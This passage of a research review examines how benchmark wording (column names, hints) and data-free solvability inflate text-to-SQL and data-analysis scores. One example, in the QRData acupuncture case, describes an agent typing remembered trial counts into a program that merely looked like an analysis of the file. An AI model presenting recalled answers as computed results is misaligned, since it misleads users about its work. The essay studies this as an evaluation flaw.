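3. Recognise that Northgate is a borough, which the question doesn't mention, and that `borough_cd` is therefore the column to filter on.
4. Find the code for Northgate. The sensor table contains only codes, so the system needs a second table that lists the boroughs by name.

The query then becomes longer:

```
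SELECT AVG(a.no2_ugm3)
FROM aq_sensor_hourly_2026_01 AS a
JOIN boroughs AS b ON a.borough_cd = b.borough_cd
WHERE b.borough_name = 'Northgate'
```

JOIN combines each reading with the row of `boroughs` that has the same code. With the privileged question, the system did not have to use this second table or work out the two column names.

Questions often leave a column unnamed, as the resident's does with the borough. In *Mention Extraction and Linking for SQL Query Generation*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a swimming question that asks for the total of "50m splits for Josefin Lillhage in lanes above 8". The words "50m splits" and "lanes" closely resemble the columns Split (50m) and Lane, but the column Name does not appear in the question, so the system has to infer it from the swimmer's name. Ma and colleagues call this an implicit mention and describe it as challenging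 but not uncommon.

### Systems that had learned from Spider

In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a system that did well on Spider would also do well on other people's questions. They trained a model on Spider and WikiSQL and tested it on eight older datasets, each about a single database that the model had not seen. The model received each database's schema but not its contents.

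They also estimated how often a question names every column that the correct query compares with a value. For example, a question about professionals "who live in the state of Hawaii" names the column `state`. The table shows both results, with accuracy measured by running the queries.

| Dataset | Questions that name these columns | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| GeoQuery | 32.4% | 41.6% |
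| Academic | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 7.0% | 19.8% |
| IMDB | 4.6% | 24.6% |
| Scholar | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Advising | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| ATIS | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Restaurants | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The two columns are closely correlated, but these datasets differ in more than wording. ATIS, which is about flights, has 32 tables, while Spider's databases average about five. Some datasets also have conventions nobody could guess. In Scholar, the right answer to "papers on semantic parsing" is a list of paper ID numbers, and a list of titles scores zero.

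The errors give a better idea of how much of the problem is schema linking. Suhr and colleagues read 20 predictions from each of the eight datasets. In 40% of the errors, the model compared a name with the wrong column. When asked to list "James Bond" directors, for instance, it looked for a director called James Bond instead of a film with that name. 26.9% of the errors involved conventions about what to return that the model couldn't have guessed. A query could have several errors.

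Suhr and colleagues' figure for Spider is 72.4%, but *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) reports 39.2% for the same set of questions. The lower figure leaves out questions where the query compares no column with a value, such as a request for the number of singers. Suhr and colleagues seem to have counted these as naming every column they need. If so, the two figures agree quite well, since about 55% of Spider's questions require no value from the question, and adding 39.2% of the remaining 45% gives roughly 73%.

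### Two rewrites of Spider

A cleaner test keeps the databases and the correct queries and changes only the questions. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, creating Spider-Syn from Spider's 1,034 development questions. Researchers used these questions for testing because the official test set was not public at the time. Four computer science graduate students replaced words that matched the schema with common synonyms, so that "population" might become "number of people". They kept "id", "age", "name" and "year" because these are the standard words for what they mean.

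Gan and colleagues tested systems that other researchers had trained on the original Spider. The scores are for exact match, which compares the parts of the SQL queries rather than their results.

| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 points |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 points |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 points |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 points |

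The last column is close to the wording effect W, since each pair of questions has the same correct query and usually differs by a single word or phrase. It slightly understates the effect because 161 of the 1,034 questions stayed the same. RAT-SQL with BERT loses about 25 points on the questions that changed.

RAT-SQL, among the best systems of its time, has built-in string matching. It compares short runs of words in the question with table names, column names and stored values, as Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*. Because of this matching, synonyms predictably hurt its performance.

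The errors in the queries also point to schema linking. Gan and colleagues scored each part of the SQL from RAT-SQL with BERT on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the SELECT clause, which lists the output columns, fell from 0.910 to 0.699, and the score for GROUP BY fell from 0.816 to 0.553. The score for choosing the right SQL keywords fell only from 0.897 to 0.876. The system still mostly chose the right kind of query but more often filled in the wrong columns.

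Gan and colleagues then restored the match by changing the table and column names. They gave each table and column a list of synonyms, and whenever one of these occurred in the question, it replaced the original name in the system's input. Without retraining, the system's score on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, recovering two thirds of what it had lost. This is a best case because the lists contained the same synonyms the students had used.

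Some of the remaining loss may come from the synonyms themselves. In the questions about world geography, the students replaced "country" with "State" 11 times, which could mislead a person too. One question about dogs became a question about "puppy pets", although the correct query still looks for dogs. The students had to keep the original SQL correct, but they didn't have to preserve the exact meaning of the question.

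To build Spider-Realistic, Deng and colleagues chose 508 of the more complex questions from Spider's development set. The first author then removed or paraphrased the column names by hand, except those of the output columns. For example, "the stadium with the highest capacity" became the stadium "that can accommodate the most people". The share of questions that name all the columns in their conditions fell from 39.2% to 1.8%.

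| What RAT-SQL with BERT could see | Spider, 1,034 questions | Spider-Realistic, 508 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Schema and stored values | 72.3% | 62.1% |

The 508 questions were a harder selection to begin with, so these differences of 17 and 10 points don't isolate the effect of the wording. Deng and colleagues don't report how the system did on the same questions before the rewrite. The comparison between the rows is more informative. Access to the stored values adds 2.5 points on Spider and 9.7 on Spider-Realistic, so a system can partly make up for a missing column name by finding a value such as "France" in the country column.

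Both rewrites also remove words that an outsider might well use. A concert-goer could ask about a stadium's capacity without having seen a database, and nearly everyone says "country". Many of the original questions would not count as privileged under the rules that Gomm and colleagues later drew up. The experiments therefore measure the effect of sharing words with the schema, whether or not those words are privileged. The effect could be larger or smaller for names such as `no2_ugm3`, which no ordinary question would contain.

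### KaggleDBQA

Researchers can remove the schema's vocabulary from questions by rewriting old ones or by hiding the schema from the people who write new ones. Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021), in *KaggleDBQA*, hid the schema for eight databases from Kaggle, which they kept as they found them. One database about school finances has a column called `t_fed_rev` for total federal revenue and another called `c15` for federal money that reaches school districts through a child nutrition programme.

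Twenty annotators, who didn't need to know SQL, each wrote ten questions for each of two databases, 400 in total. They saw a description of the database, the names of its tables and ten sample rows from each table, with a plain description replacing every column name. Lee and colleagues asked them to write questions that somebody might be interested in, and to avoid exact phrases from the column headings. The researchers then wrote the SQL themselves. They set aside about a third of the questions because these asked for things the systems of the time could not handle, such as percentages or a yes or no, which left 272.

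The table compares the wording with that of Spider and some of the older datasets. It gives the share of questions that name all the columns in the query's conditions and output, and how often the questions contain the query's values.

| Dataset | Columns in conditions | Output columns | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 39.2% | 48.2% | 91% |
| GeoQuery | 3.8% | 32.9% | 100% |
| Academic | 5.2% | 15.1% | 100% |
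| ATIS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.6% |
| KaggleDBQA | 8.7% | 24.6% | 73.5% |

On column names, KaggleDBQA is much closer to the older datasets than to Spider. It has the lowest share for values of all the datasets Lee and colleagues compared, and some of its questions show why. One asks how many nuclear power plants in Japan are "in preparation", but the database uses the status "Under Construction". Another asks how many food samples come from other countries. The correct query looks for the value 2 in the `origin` column, where 2 means imported.

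The annotators saw the data, so their questions are not fully independent of it. One asks for "the most common cause of the fire (code) in the database", which refers to both the database itself and a coded column. Someone worried about wildfires who hadn't seen the data would be unlikely to ask for a code.

RAT-SQL scored 65.6% on Spider's test set but only 13.56% on KaggleDBQA, and EditSQL fell from 53.4% to 11.73%. Like the datasets that Suhr and colleagues tested, KaggleDBQA differs from Spider in more than wording. Its queries are also more complex on average, and its column names are harder to read.

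Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the last of these causes. They expanded the abbreviated column names, so that `t_fed_rev` became "total federal revenue", without changing the questions or the query logic. Spider-Syn did the reverse, changing the questions but not the schema. All the systems in the next table had first trained on a few questions about each database.

| RAT-SQL's additional help | Original names | Expanded names |
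|---|---|---|
| None | 17.96% | 23.09% |
| Training on the other KaggleDBQA databases | 22.82% | 25.60% |
| The same training, plus column descriptions | 26.77% | 27.83% |

Readable names added 5 points to the plain system but 1 point to the system with column descriptions. With 185 test questions, 1 point is two questions, so the last row shows no clear effect. Column descriptions seem to provide much of the same help as readable names.

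Even the best of these scores is far below RAT-SQL's score on Spider, so most of the gap must come from something other than abbreviations. The low scores also make the effect of column names look small, because a query with the right column still fails if the rest of it is wrong.

### BIRD's hints

In BIRD, a note beside the question can provide the help. Li and colleagues call these notes external knowledge, and later papers call them evidence or hints. For the air-quality example, the note might read "nitrogen dioxide refers to no2_ugm3; Northgate refers to borough_cd = '07'". A system that receives it gets both the column and the value, even if the question is worded naturally. A measure of privileged wording based only on the questions would miss this help.

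Li and colleagues tested some systems with and without the notes. With the notes, T5-Large, an older language model that they trained on BIRD, doubled its score on the test questions from 10.38% to 20.94%. For DIN-SQL, a method that used GPT-4, they report only the result with notes, 55.9%.

The improvement doesn't come purely from schema linking, because the notes also help in other ways. *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about schools in Riverside with the puzzling phrase "average of average math score". The note defines this as the sum of the schools' average scores divided by the number of schools, which clarifies an underspecified calculation rather than helping to find a column.

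Later work confirms that systems depend on the human-written notes. *SEED* (2025) reports that existing systems lose substantial accuracy without them. To address this, it generates similar notes automatically from the schema, documentation and sample values. It also found that about 7% of the human-written notes for BIRD's development questions contain mistakes, so they are sometimes harmful.

*DIVER* (2026) goes further and calls the notes answer leakage. It measured the overlap between the notes and the gold queries and found that the notes often contain literal pieces of the SQL. Systems trained with the notes did significantly worse without them, while those trained without them held up better. This looks like shortcut learning in the strict sense, because training that always includes a note does little to teach a system to work without one.

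A text-to-SQL system could reasonably read the documentation that companies write for their databases, as RAT-SQL did with KaggleDBQA's column descriptions. But a data dictionary describes every column, so the system still has to find the relevant entry, whereas a BIRD note covers only what one question needs. Only someone who knows how to answer the question could have selected that information.

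Many researchers still supply the notes. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a note with each of BIRD's 1,534 development questions but none with Spider's, because Spider has no notes. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks therefore understates how much harder BIRD would be for a user without an expert's help.

### Do strong models still need the help?

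The systems that did badly on Spider-Syn in 2021 encoded far less knowledge about the world than current language models do. A model that has learned that "number of residents" means population should still pick the right column when a question uses that phrase.

More recently, Glass and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to write SQL. They measured its execution accuracy on both rewrites of Spider, first with each database's full schema and then with only the columns that the correct query uses.

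| What the model received | Spider | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 78.7% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Only the needed columns | 84.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

Synonyms lowered the model's score by 9 points when it had the full schema, but by only 1.7 when it didn't have to pick the columns. About 7 of the 9 points therefore come from schema linking, and the rest may come from synonyms that changed the meaning or made the question harder to follow. The 9-point drop is less than half the drop for RAT-SQL with BERT, though the 2021 experiment used exact match, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

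This is still a small model by current standards, and it had trained on Spider's original questions, which could have taught it to look for repeated names. A much stronger model without that training might lose less.

Maamari and colleagues appear to go further in their 2024 paper. Many text-to-SQL systems first select the columns that seem relevant and then write the query using only those. Maamari and colleagues claim that strong models no longer need this selection step, as long as the whole schema fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

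Researchers tested 12 models on a tenth of BIRD's development questions. In one experiment, each model received all the columns it needed, along with a varying number of irrelevant ones. The gap between the best and worst models was about 14 points with no irrelevant columns and about 28 points when 99% of the columns were irrelevant, because the stronger models were better at ignoring irrelevant columns.

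Real selection methods also make mistakes. The strictest one Maamari and colleagues tried reduced the share of irrelevant columns from about 95% to 10%, but it kept all the needed columns for only 77% of the questions. The other 23% were almost certain to be answered incorrectly. Adding this method to a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the system's accuracy from 60.5% to 55.8%. For weaker models such as Llama 3.1-8b, at least one of the selection methods helped.

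Maamari and colleagues found that a strong model can write queries without a separate program to select columns. The model still has to match the question to the schema, but it does this while writing the query. These experiments can't show whether column names in the question make that matching easier, because they all used BIRD's original questions and the prompt had a slot for BIRD's hints.

There is also evidence against the claim itself. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) presents a better selection method that searches once by table and once by column, then merges the results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it found 93% of the needed columns and tables, and about a quarter of what it selected was irrelevant. Giving models only the selected part of the schema instead of all of it raised accuracy on BIRD by 5.8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.4 for GPT-4o-mini, and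 3 each for a DeepSeek model and a small Qwen model.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A selection step helps if it discards a lot and rarely loses a needed column, and it helps weaker models more. Maamari and colleagues tested cruder selection methods and drew their conclusion mainly from the strongest models of 2024, while Nahid and colleagues used mostly smaller or cheaper models.

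The method from Nahid and colleagues closed about half the gap between the full schema and a perfect column selection for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a perfect selection would add about 11 points. A perfect selection helps more than a column name in the question because it removes every wrong column. On BIRD, leaked column names would therefore probably add less than 11 points for these two models, which had already received the hints.

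Embedding models seem to have more trouble finding the right columns than models that write SQL. In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings*, Vogel, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models on 2,157 BIRD questions whose columns can be identified from their names alone. Every model they tested on this task did notably worse on it than at finding columns similar to a given column. General text models did best. Several models designed for tables did worse because their vectors reflect what a column contains more than how people ask about it.

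### What the newer tests leave open

None of these studies tests one of the strongest models of 2026 on the same questions with and without column names. The closest is *SPENCE* (2026), which rewrote questions from Spider and related benchmarks using sentence structures increasingly different from the originals. On Spider, accuracy fell from the first rewrite onwards, and every model lost more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant rewrites.

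That experiment varied the grammar of the questions but not the column names. The paper attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on Spider's questions and did better on familiar wording. This is plausible because Spider has been public since 2018. It also makes results on Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic harder to interpret today. If a current model does worse on "number of people" than on "population", the cause may be the missing column name or just the unfamiliar wording.

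Newer databases would avoid some of this, but comparable results are scarce. Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, is meant to resemble real database work more closely. The August review *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) omits a results table for Spider 2.0 because the systems it covers had not published directly comparable scores. Even comparable scores would not isolate the effect of wording, which would require two differently worded versions of the same tasks.

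The argument that strong models can do without a selection step is weakest for large company databases. Maamari and colleagues acknowledge that the schema of a real data warehouse often doesn't fit into the context window. A system then has to search for columns much as it searches for tables, and a rare column name in the question could be as useful as it was in the keyword search over the city's 4,000 tables.

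Better models are unlikely to remove the effect for every kind of name. A model with enough general knowledge can work out abbreviations such as `t_fed_rev` and `no2_ugm3`, so leaking one in the question probably helps a strong model little today, at least when it can see the whole schema. But general knowledge can't reveal that `c15` means child nutrition or that 07 means Northgate. To learn that, the system needs a data dictionary, a lookup table or a revealing pattern in the data. Without any of these, it can't work out which code to use unless the question contains it.

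## Can the questions be answered without the data?

A question that contains `no2_ugm3` reveals which column to use, but a system still has to open the table to learn which borough had the worst air. A model can answer some benchmark questions correctly without the data files. This data-free solvability undermines a score more than privileged wording does, because the system can skip the analysis as well as the search.

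The check for whether questions can be answered without the data comes from reading comprehension, where researchers ask the questions without the passage and call the result a question-only baseline. A score well above chance means that the answers can be inferred from the questions or that the system had already learned them. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested the language model BART on SQuAD's questions without the passages. BART had trouble reproducing even facts it had been trained on, and it struggled to answer questions even when it had retained the relevant fact. The check matters more now because models retain far more facts and many data-analysis benchmarks use public files and textbook examples.

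### Taking the files away

*DSGym*, a framework for testing and training data-science agents released in January 2026, applied the check to three benchmarks. QRData, from *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has 411 questions about data from textbooks, online courses and research papers. DiscoveryBench asks for findings, such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. DAEval is the question set of InfiAgent-DABench. The agents received the text of each task without its files and could not search the web.

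| Benchmark | Typical answer | Average drop without the files | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | A number or one of a few options | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | A finding in a sentence | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | Numbers or labels in a fixed format | 86.8% | 13.2% |

These drops are almost certainly percentages of the score with the files, not percentage points. The best reported score on DiscoveryBench is 33.7 out of 100, according to *Agentics 2.0* (2026), so it can't drop by 44.4 points. A drop of 86.8 points is also impossible on a cleaned-up version of DAEval, where the 13 models in the main comparison in *DSGym* average about 84% with the files.

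Without the files, a model that scored 60% on QRData would fall to about 36% accuracy, and one that scored 85% on DAEval would fall to about 11%.

Some of that 36% would be luck. One QRData question has two possible answers, "treatment group" and "control group", so a coin toss gets it right half the time. Others ask which of two things causes the other and offer three or four options, as the examples in *AIRepr* (2025) show, so chance is 33% or 25%. *CLADE* (2026), a paper on answering medical questions from incomplete evidence, uses a standard correction for guessing:

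k = (acc − c) / (1 − c)

Here acc is the accuracy, c is the chance rate and k is the estimated share of questions that the model answers without guessing. In the paper's example, a small model picked the right disease from five options 25.1% of the time, so k is (0.251 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 6%. On two-option questions, an accuracy of 60% gives a k of only 20%.

Suppose that 40% of QRData's questions are multiple-choice, with an average 40% chance of guessing correctly, and that the rest ask for numbers nobody could guess. Blind guessing would then score 16%, nearly half of the 36% in the example above. So the fact that models keep 59.5% of their performance on QRData without the files doesn't show that they know the answers to anything like 59.5% of its questions.

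### Knowledge, clues and memory

*DSGym* describes three ways, apart from luck, to answer a question without the data: general knowledge of the subject, reasoning from clues in the prompt, and memory of the benchmark item or its source.

General knowledge is enough for a QRData question that asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. The agent reasoned that a variable with this name usually records whether somebody smokes, and answered "categorical" without trying to open the file. (It was a good bet, but no more than that. The column could have held the number of cigarettes per day.)

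Models may also be able to answer questions about cause and effect without the data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do well on causal questions about widely discussed topics but struggle to discover new causal relationships or estimate specific effects. *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* reports that models tested on QRData have causal knowledge from their training but can hardly combine it with the data they are given. A correct answer to a causal question in QRData is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the data.

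How well a model can answer from general knowledge depends on what people have written about the subject. In another test in *CLADE*, a larger model had to pick the disease that a drug treats from five options, again without any documents. It was right 84.2% of the time when the drug's Wikipedia article mentioned the disease and 44.0% when it didn't, compared with 20% by chance.

*DiscoveryBench* (2024) is the clearest case of prompts that contain clues to the answer. It treats a finding as a relationship between certain variables in a certain context. Each question states two of these three parts and leaves out the third. For example, one finding is that socioeconomic status has a slightly larger effect on finishing college for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). The question asks how the effect compares between the sexes, which leaves three broad answers: larger for women, larger for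 men, or about the same.

The scoring rule adds to the problem by giving partial credit. A language model compares the answer with the gold finding on context, variables and relationship, so an agent can earn much of the credit by restating the question. DiscoveryBench aims for questions with only one answer, which is sensible for scoring, but adding detail to a question to achieve this leaves less for the agent to discover.

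*GenoMAS* (2025), which presents a system for genomic research, tested 20 DiscoveryBench tasks with a baseline that wrote down a finding without any analysis. The baseline scored about 70 out of 100 on 9 of the tasks, mostly by echoing the question, and about 1.5 on the other 11. The large gap is expected because the paper sorted the tasks by whether the baseline could solve them, but it is surprising that the baseline could solve as many as 9 of the 20.

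The baseline averages about 32 across all 20 tasks, close to the best reported score of 33.7 for systems that do analyse the data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *GenoMAS* used a different model as the judge and only a small sample of tasks. Still, a low score on DiscoveryBench doesn't show that an agent did any analysis.

The third example, a QRData question about a trial of acupuncture for migraine, can be answered from memory. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) prints the question in full. The question states that 43 patients received real acupuncture and 46 a placebo, names the file `migraine.csv`, and asks which group had the higher percentage of pain-free patients after 24 hours.

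The agent recognised the trial as a well-known textbook case. It first searched the computer for data files and found only code. It then wrote a short program that looked like an analysis, but it had typed in from memory how many patients became free of pain, 10 of the 43 treated and 2 of the 46 others. The program calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent answered "treatment group".

Without those counts, it would be hard to tell how the agent got the answer, because the prompt supplied the group sizes, a guess would be right half the time, and anyone would expect a textbook example to show a treatment that works. Editing the file so that the placebo group did better would show whether an agent with access to the file relied on the data. Data from a new trial with an unexpected result would expose an agent that relied on expectation.

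Memorisation does not explain all of the data-free answers, although Together AI's *DSGym* (2026), a summary of the project on the company's website, attributes them to it. A model can guess that "smoke" is a category without having seen the smoking dataset, and the baseline that echoed DiscoveryBench's questions needed no memory of the studies behind them.

### The three-of-five filter

To remove such questions, *DSGym* gives each task to five models without the data and drops it if at least three answer correctly. Requiring three correct answers protects a question from one model's lucky guess or unusual memory. It protects two-option questions poorly, however. If all five models guess at random and independently, the chance that at least three are right is:

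| Number of options | Chance that the filter drops the question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 10% |

In practice the guesses aren't independent. Models trained on similar text probably all tend to guess that the treatment group does better, which would make the filter drop more questions where that guess is correct and keep more where it is wrong. The filter also keeps any question that only two of the five models can answer without the data, so passing it doesn't prove that a question requires the files.

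The number of removed tasks can be inferred from the reported accuracies, which fit 251 remaining questions from QRData and 181 from DAEval. Adding DABstep's 450 questions and 90 new biology tasks gives 972, exactly the stated number of analysis tasks in the collection, so none of them can come from DiscoveryBench. QRData therefore lost 160 of its 411 questions (39%), and DAEval lost 76 of 257 (30%).

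The team removed some of these questions because they were faulty, not because they failed the data-free test. One QRData question listed "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain" as both option A and option B, and its gold answer was option C, "No causal relationship exists". (A model could also get that one right without the data.) *AIRepr* removed 18 such questions from QRData. A DAEval question about vaccination rates asked for a yes or no and a p-value, which measures how surprising a difference would be if only chance were at work, but the recorded answer was only "no".

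Faults must account for a good part of the questions lost from DAEval. If the five models averaged 11% without the data, they gave about 141 correct answers in total. Each question the filter removed accounts for at least three of those answers, so the filter could have removed at most 47 questions. The other 29 or more must have gone for different reasons.

On a version of QRData without the faulty questions, the filter lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by up to about 21% in relative terms. Small open models lost the most. *DSGym* infers that shortcuts had contributed a good deal to the unfiltered scores.

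The drop alone doesn't show that agents use the shortcuts when they have the files. Questions that several models can answer blind are probably easy with the data as well, and removing easy questions lowers any score. Suppose the filter removes 50 of 300 questions, and a model with the files correctly answers 45 of those 50 and 150 of the other 250. Its accuracy falls from 65% to 60% after filtering, even if it opened the file and did the calculation every time. Whether or not agents use the shortcuts, the filtered score is the better measure of analysis, because the remaining questions are harder to answer without it.

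### Datasets that models remember

A model can also memorise a dataset without having seen the benchmark's questions. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that language models could reproduce some public tables word for word, and that larger models consistently memorised more. Models were more likely to memorise the first rows of a table than the rest, and sometimes could not recognise the later rows. Even then, they had often learned how the columns relate.

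A second paper with the main title *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, 2024) measured how this affects scores by comparing datasets that models had seen in training with datasets released later. The models were given a few example rows and had to predict the outcome for a new one, a task called few-shot learning. They did better on the datasets they had seen, which suggests that some published results are too high. But they also did fairly well on the new datasets, and their performance held up surprisingly well when the data was transformed. Bordt attributes much of the performance on new datasets to general knowledge.

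Many researchers don't check whether a model has already trained on the test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) looked at five papers that tested language models on public tables from sites such as Kaggle. The models had almost certainly trained on those tables, yet none of the papers tested for contamination.

In text-to-SQL, memory of the schema may matter more than memory of the rows. A model that has memorized a public database's schema can write a query for it even if the prompt describes the database poorly. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) tests this idea in two ways. It compares GPT-3.5's performance on databases the model may have seen and on databases it had certainly not seen. It also degrades the information given about the databases, because a model that has memorized a database well should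 perform almost as well without the missing information.

The comparison with hidden databases can mislead because the new databases may be harder. Degrading the input avoids this problem because the questions and databases stay the same. But a model could fill in a missing column called `country` from general knowledge, so only recovering a name that nobody could guess, such as `c15` in KaggleDBQA, is clear evidence of memory.

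Both tests check for memorization of the databases, whereas the one in *SPENCE* checks for memorization of the questions. A model could have memorized Spider's databases without having memorized any of its questions.

Memorizing a table's schema doesn't let a model answer a question without the data. A model that had memorized the schema of the city's sensor table could write the correct query for the resident, but it could not determine which borough had the worst air without the readings. Memorizing rows would help only if the model had memorized enough of them. DAEval's files average about 9,640 rows, and the first twenty would be of little use for calculating a correlation.

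### Privileged wording and data-free answers

DAEval shows that a benchmark can have mostly privileged wording and still require the data. Gomm and colleagues classed 70% of its questions as privileged, but without the files, models lost 86.8% of their score on DAEval, about twice the loss on the other two benchmarks.

The way Hu and colleagues built DAEval explains both results. GPT-3.5 summarised the columns of each file, and GPT-4 wrote questions from the summary, so it had the column names from the start. The fixed answer format often requires an exact figure. One question, which reads like instructions for a program, asks the agent to add the columns "SibSp" and "Parch" to create a column called "FamilySize", then calculate its correlation with "Fare". The gold answer is 0.21.

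The wording specifies every column and the whole method, but not the answer. A correlation rounded to two decimal places can take 201 values between −1 and 1, so a random guess has about a 0.5% chance of being right. General knowledge improves the odds only slightly. Larger families presumably paid more in total, so a model might guess that the correlation is between 0.10 and 0.40, which still leaves 31 values.

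The column names could also help a model recall a known dataset. "SibSp", "Parch" and "Fare" come from the Titanic passenger list used in many introductory data science courses, and a model that recognises them can interpret them and predict the other columns. If it has memorised a published correlation for the standard list, it could give that as its answer. But DAEval's file, a copy from GitHub called `test_ave.csv`, may contain different rows. A model could not have memorised a correlation for `no2_ugm3` in a city's internal table.

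Whether a question can be answered without the data seems to depend more on the form of the answer than on the wording of the question. A single option is easy to guess, a figure with two decimals is hard, and a long list is harder still. *TANQ*, a benchmark whose answers are whole tables, fits this pattern. *TANQ* (2024) reports that Gemini Flash reached an F1 score of 60.7 with the evidence supplied, compared with 73.0 for people. Without the evidence, the scores of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o fell significantly. The models could still produce some of the rows, but their tables were too short.

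Some data-independent questions can also be answered without the data. Any sports fan might ask the WikiTableQuestions question about when Greece last held the Summer Olympics, and any current model should know that the answer is 2004. The DiscoveryBench question about finishing college also uses ordinary words, and the benchmark by design allows the terms in its questions to differ from those in the data. Rewording a benchmark to remove column names would not stop models from answering such questions without the data, and a data-free test would find few of the privileged questions in DAEval.

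The two flaws occur together when a column's name contains the answer. In the question about "smoke", the name identifies the column and also suggests what type of variable it is. A DAEval question comes close to being another case. It asks which numerical variable has the strongest correlation with countries' happiness scores. The gold answer is "Happiness Rank", with a negative correlation, because the rank is just the order of the scores. The question doesn't list the columns, but if it did, a model could infer the answer from their names without seeing any scores. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the file, left the rank out because it follows from the score, chose GDP per person instead, and got the question wrong.

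## Does a high score on privileged questions still show analytical skill?

A high score on privileged questions is good evidence that a system can compute, and sometimes that it can plan a long analysis. It is weak evidence that the system can work out what somebody wants to know or find the data, because the wording of the questions already gives much of that information. InfiAgent-DABench and DABstep have similar shares of privileged questions but require very different amounts of analysis.

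### What the wording leaves to do

One InfiAgent-DABench question leaves the agent with almost no decisions to make. The agent has to predict which Titanic passengers survived, using linear regression, a named software library and seven named columns from `Pclass` to `Embarked`. The question also specifies how to encode two of the columns, what share of the passengers to set aside for testing, and the random seed, which makes the random split repeatable. The gold answer is an accuracy of 0.78.

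The agent has one small decision left, which is how to turn linear regression outputs such as 0.63 into yes or no. It would presumably use a cut-off of 0.5. The question already specifies linear regression, which is not a very good choice. Most analysts would use logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome, but an agent that did so could get a slightly different accuracy and lose the point.

Hu and colleagues intended this. They prompted GPT-4 to add constraints until students would not have to "determine the statistical methods or parameters by themselves". They then ran OpenAI's data-analysis tool three times on each question, kept an answer only if all three runs agreed, and had experts check the result. The benchmark therefore consists of questions that a commercial agent could already answer consistently in 2023 or early 2024.

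These questions still test computation. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the data files from InfiAgent-DABench, with and without the ability to run code. GPT-5.2 scored 19.5% without code and 80.9% with it, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 36.6% and 89.5%. On TableBench, whose Wikipedia tables are mostly small enough to read directly, code raised Claude 4.5 Opus's score only from 74.0% to 74.4%. Most of a high score on InfiAgent-DABench therefore comes from writing and running working code, which a column name in the question can't replace.

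*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes et al., 2025) leaves more of the planning to the agent. The paper documents an attempt at one task, based on the work of the payments company Adyen. The agent had to list the "Fee IDs" that applied to the merchant `Belles_cookbook_store` on the tenth day of 2023. Both terms look privileged, since a shopkeeper would ask what fees the shop had to pay and wouldn't write its name with underscores.

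The agent, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had seven files, including a manual, a list of over 1,000 fees and a table of more than 138,000 payments. It worked as follows:

1. It listed the files and read the manual.
2. It found the shop's record, which gave its account type and business category.
3. It looked at a sample fee and saw that nine conditions can determine whether a fee applies, such as the card scheme and the merchant's category.
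4. It found the shop's 37 payments for that day, which fell into 17 types.
5. It compared these types with the fees and reported 32 fee IDs.

The answer was wrong because the agent's program checked only five of the nine conditions, so its list included fees that did not apply. Some fees depend on a merchant's fraud rate and payment volume for the month, which the agent should have calculated from the payments table. The manual, which the agent had read at the start, explains this. Having the exact merchant name helped the agent find the merchant's record, but did not help it with the missing conditions.

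The two questions leave quite different abilities to test:

| Ability | Titanic question | Fee question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the need | Almost nothing left | Work out from the manual when a fee "applies" |
| Find the data | One file, supplied | Seven files, supplied |
| Match words to columns and values | Names given | Merchant name given; fee conditions not |
| Choose a method | Given | Plan several dependent steps |
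| Compute | Yes | Yes |

Agents mostly failed at such planning in early 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76.4% on DABstep's easy tasks and 14.6% on the hard ones. A high score on the hard tasks would be real evidence of planning, but on fewer kinds of problem than the number of tasks suggests. Egg and colleagues made the 378 hard tasks from 23 core questions, writing about 16 versions of each by changing details such as the month or the merchant. An agent that learned to apply one more rule from the manual could therefore become able to solve every version of a question.

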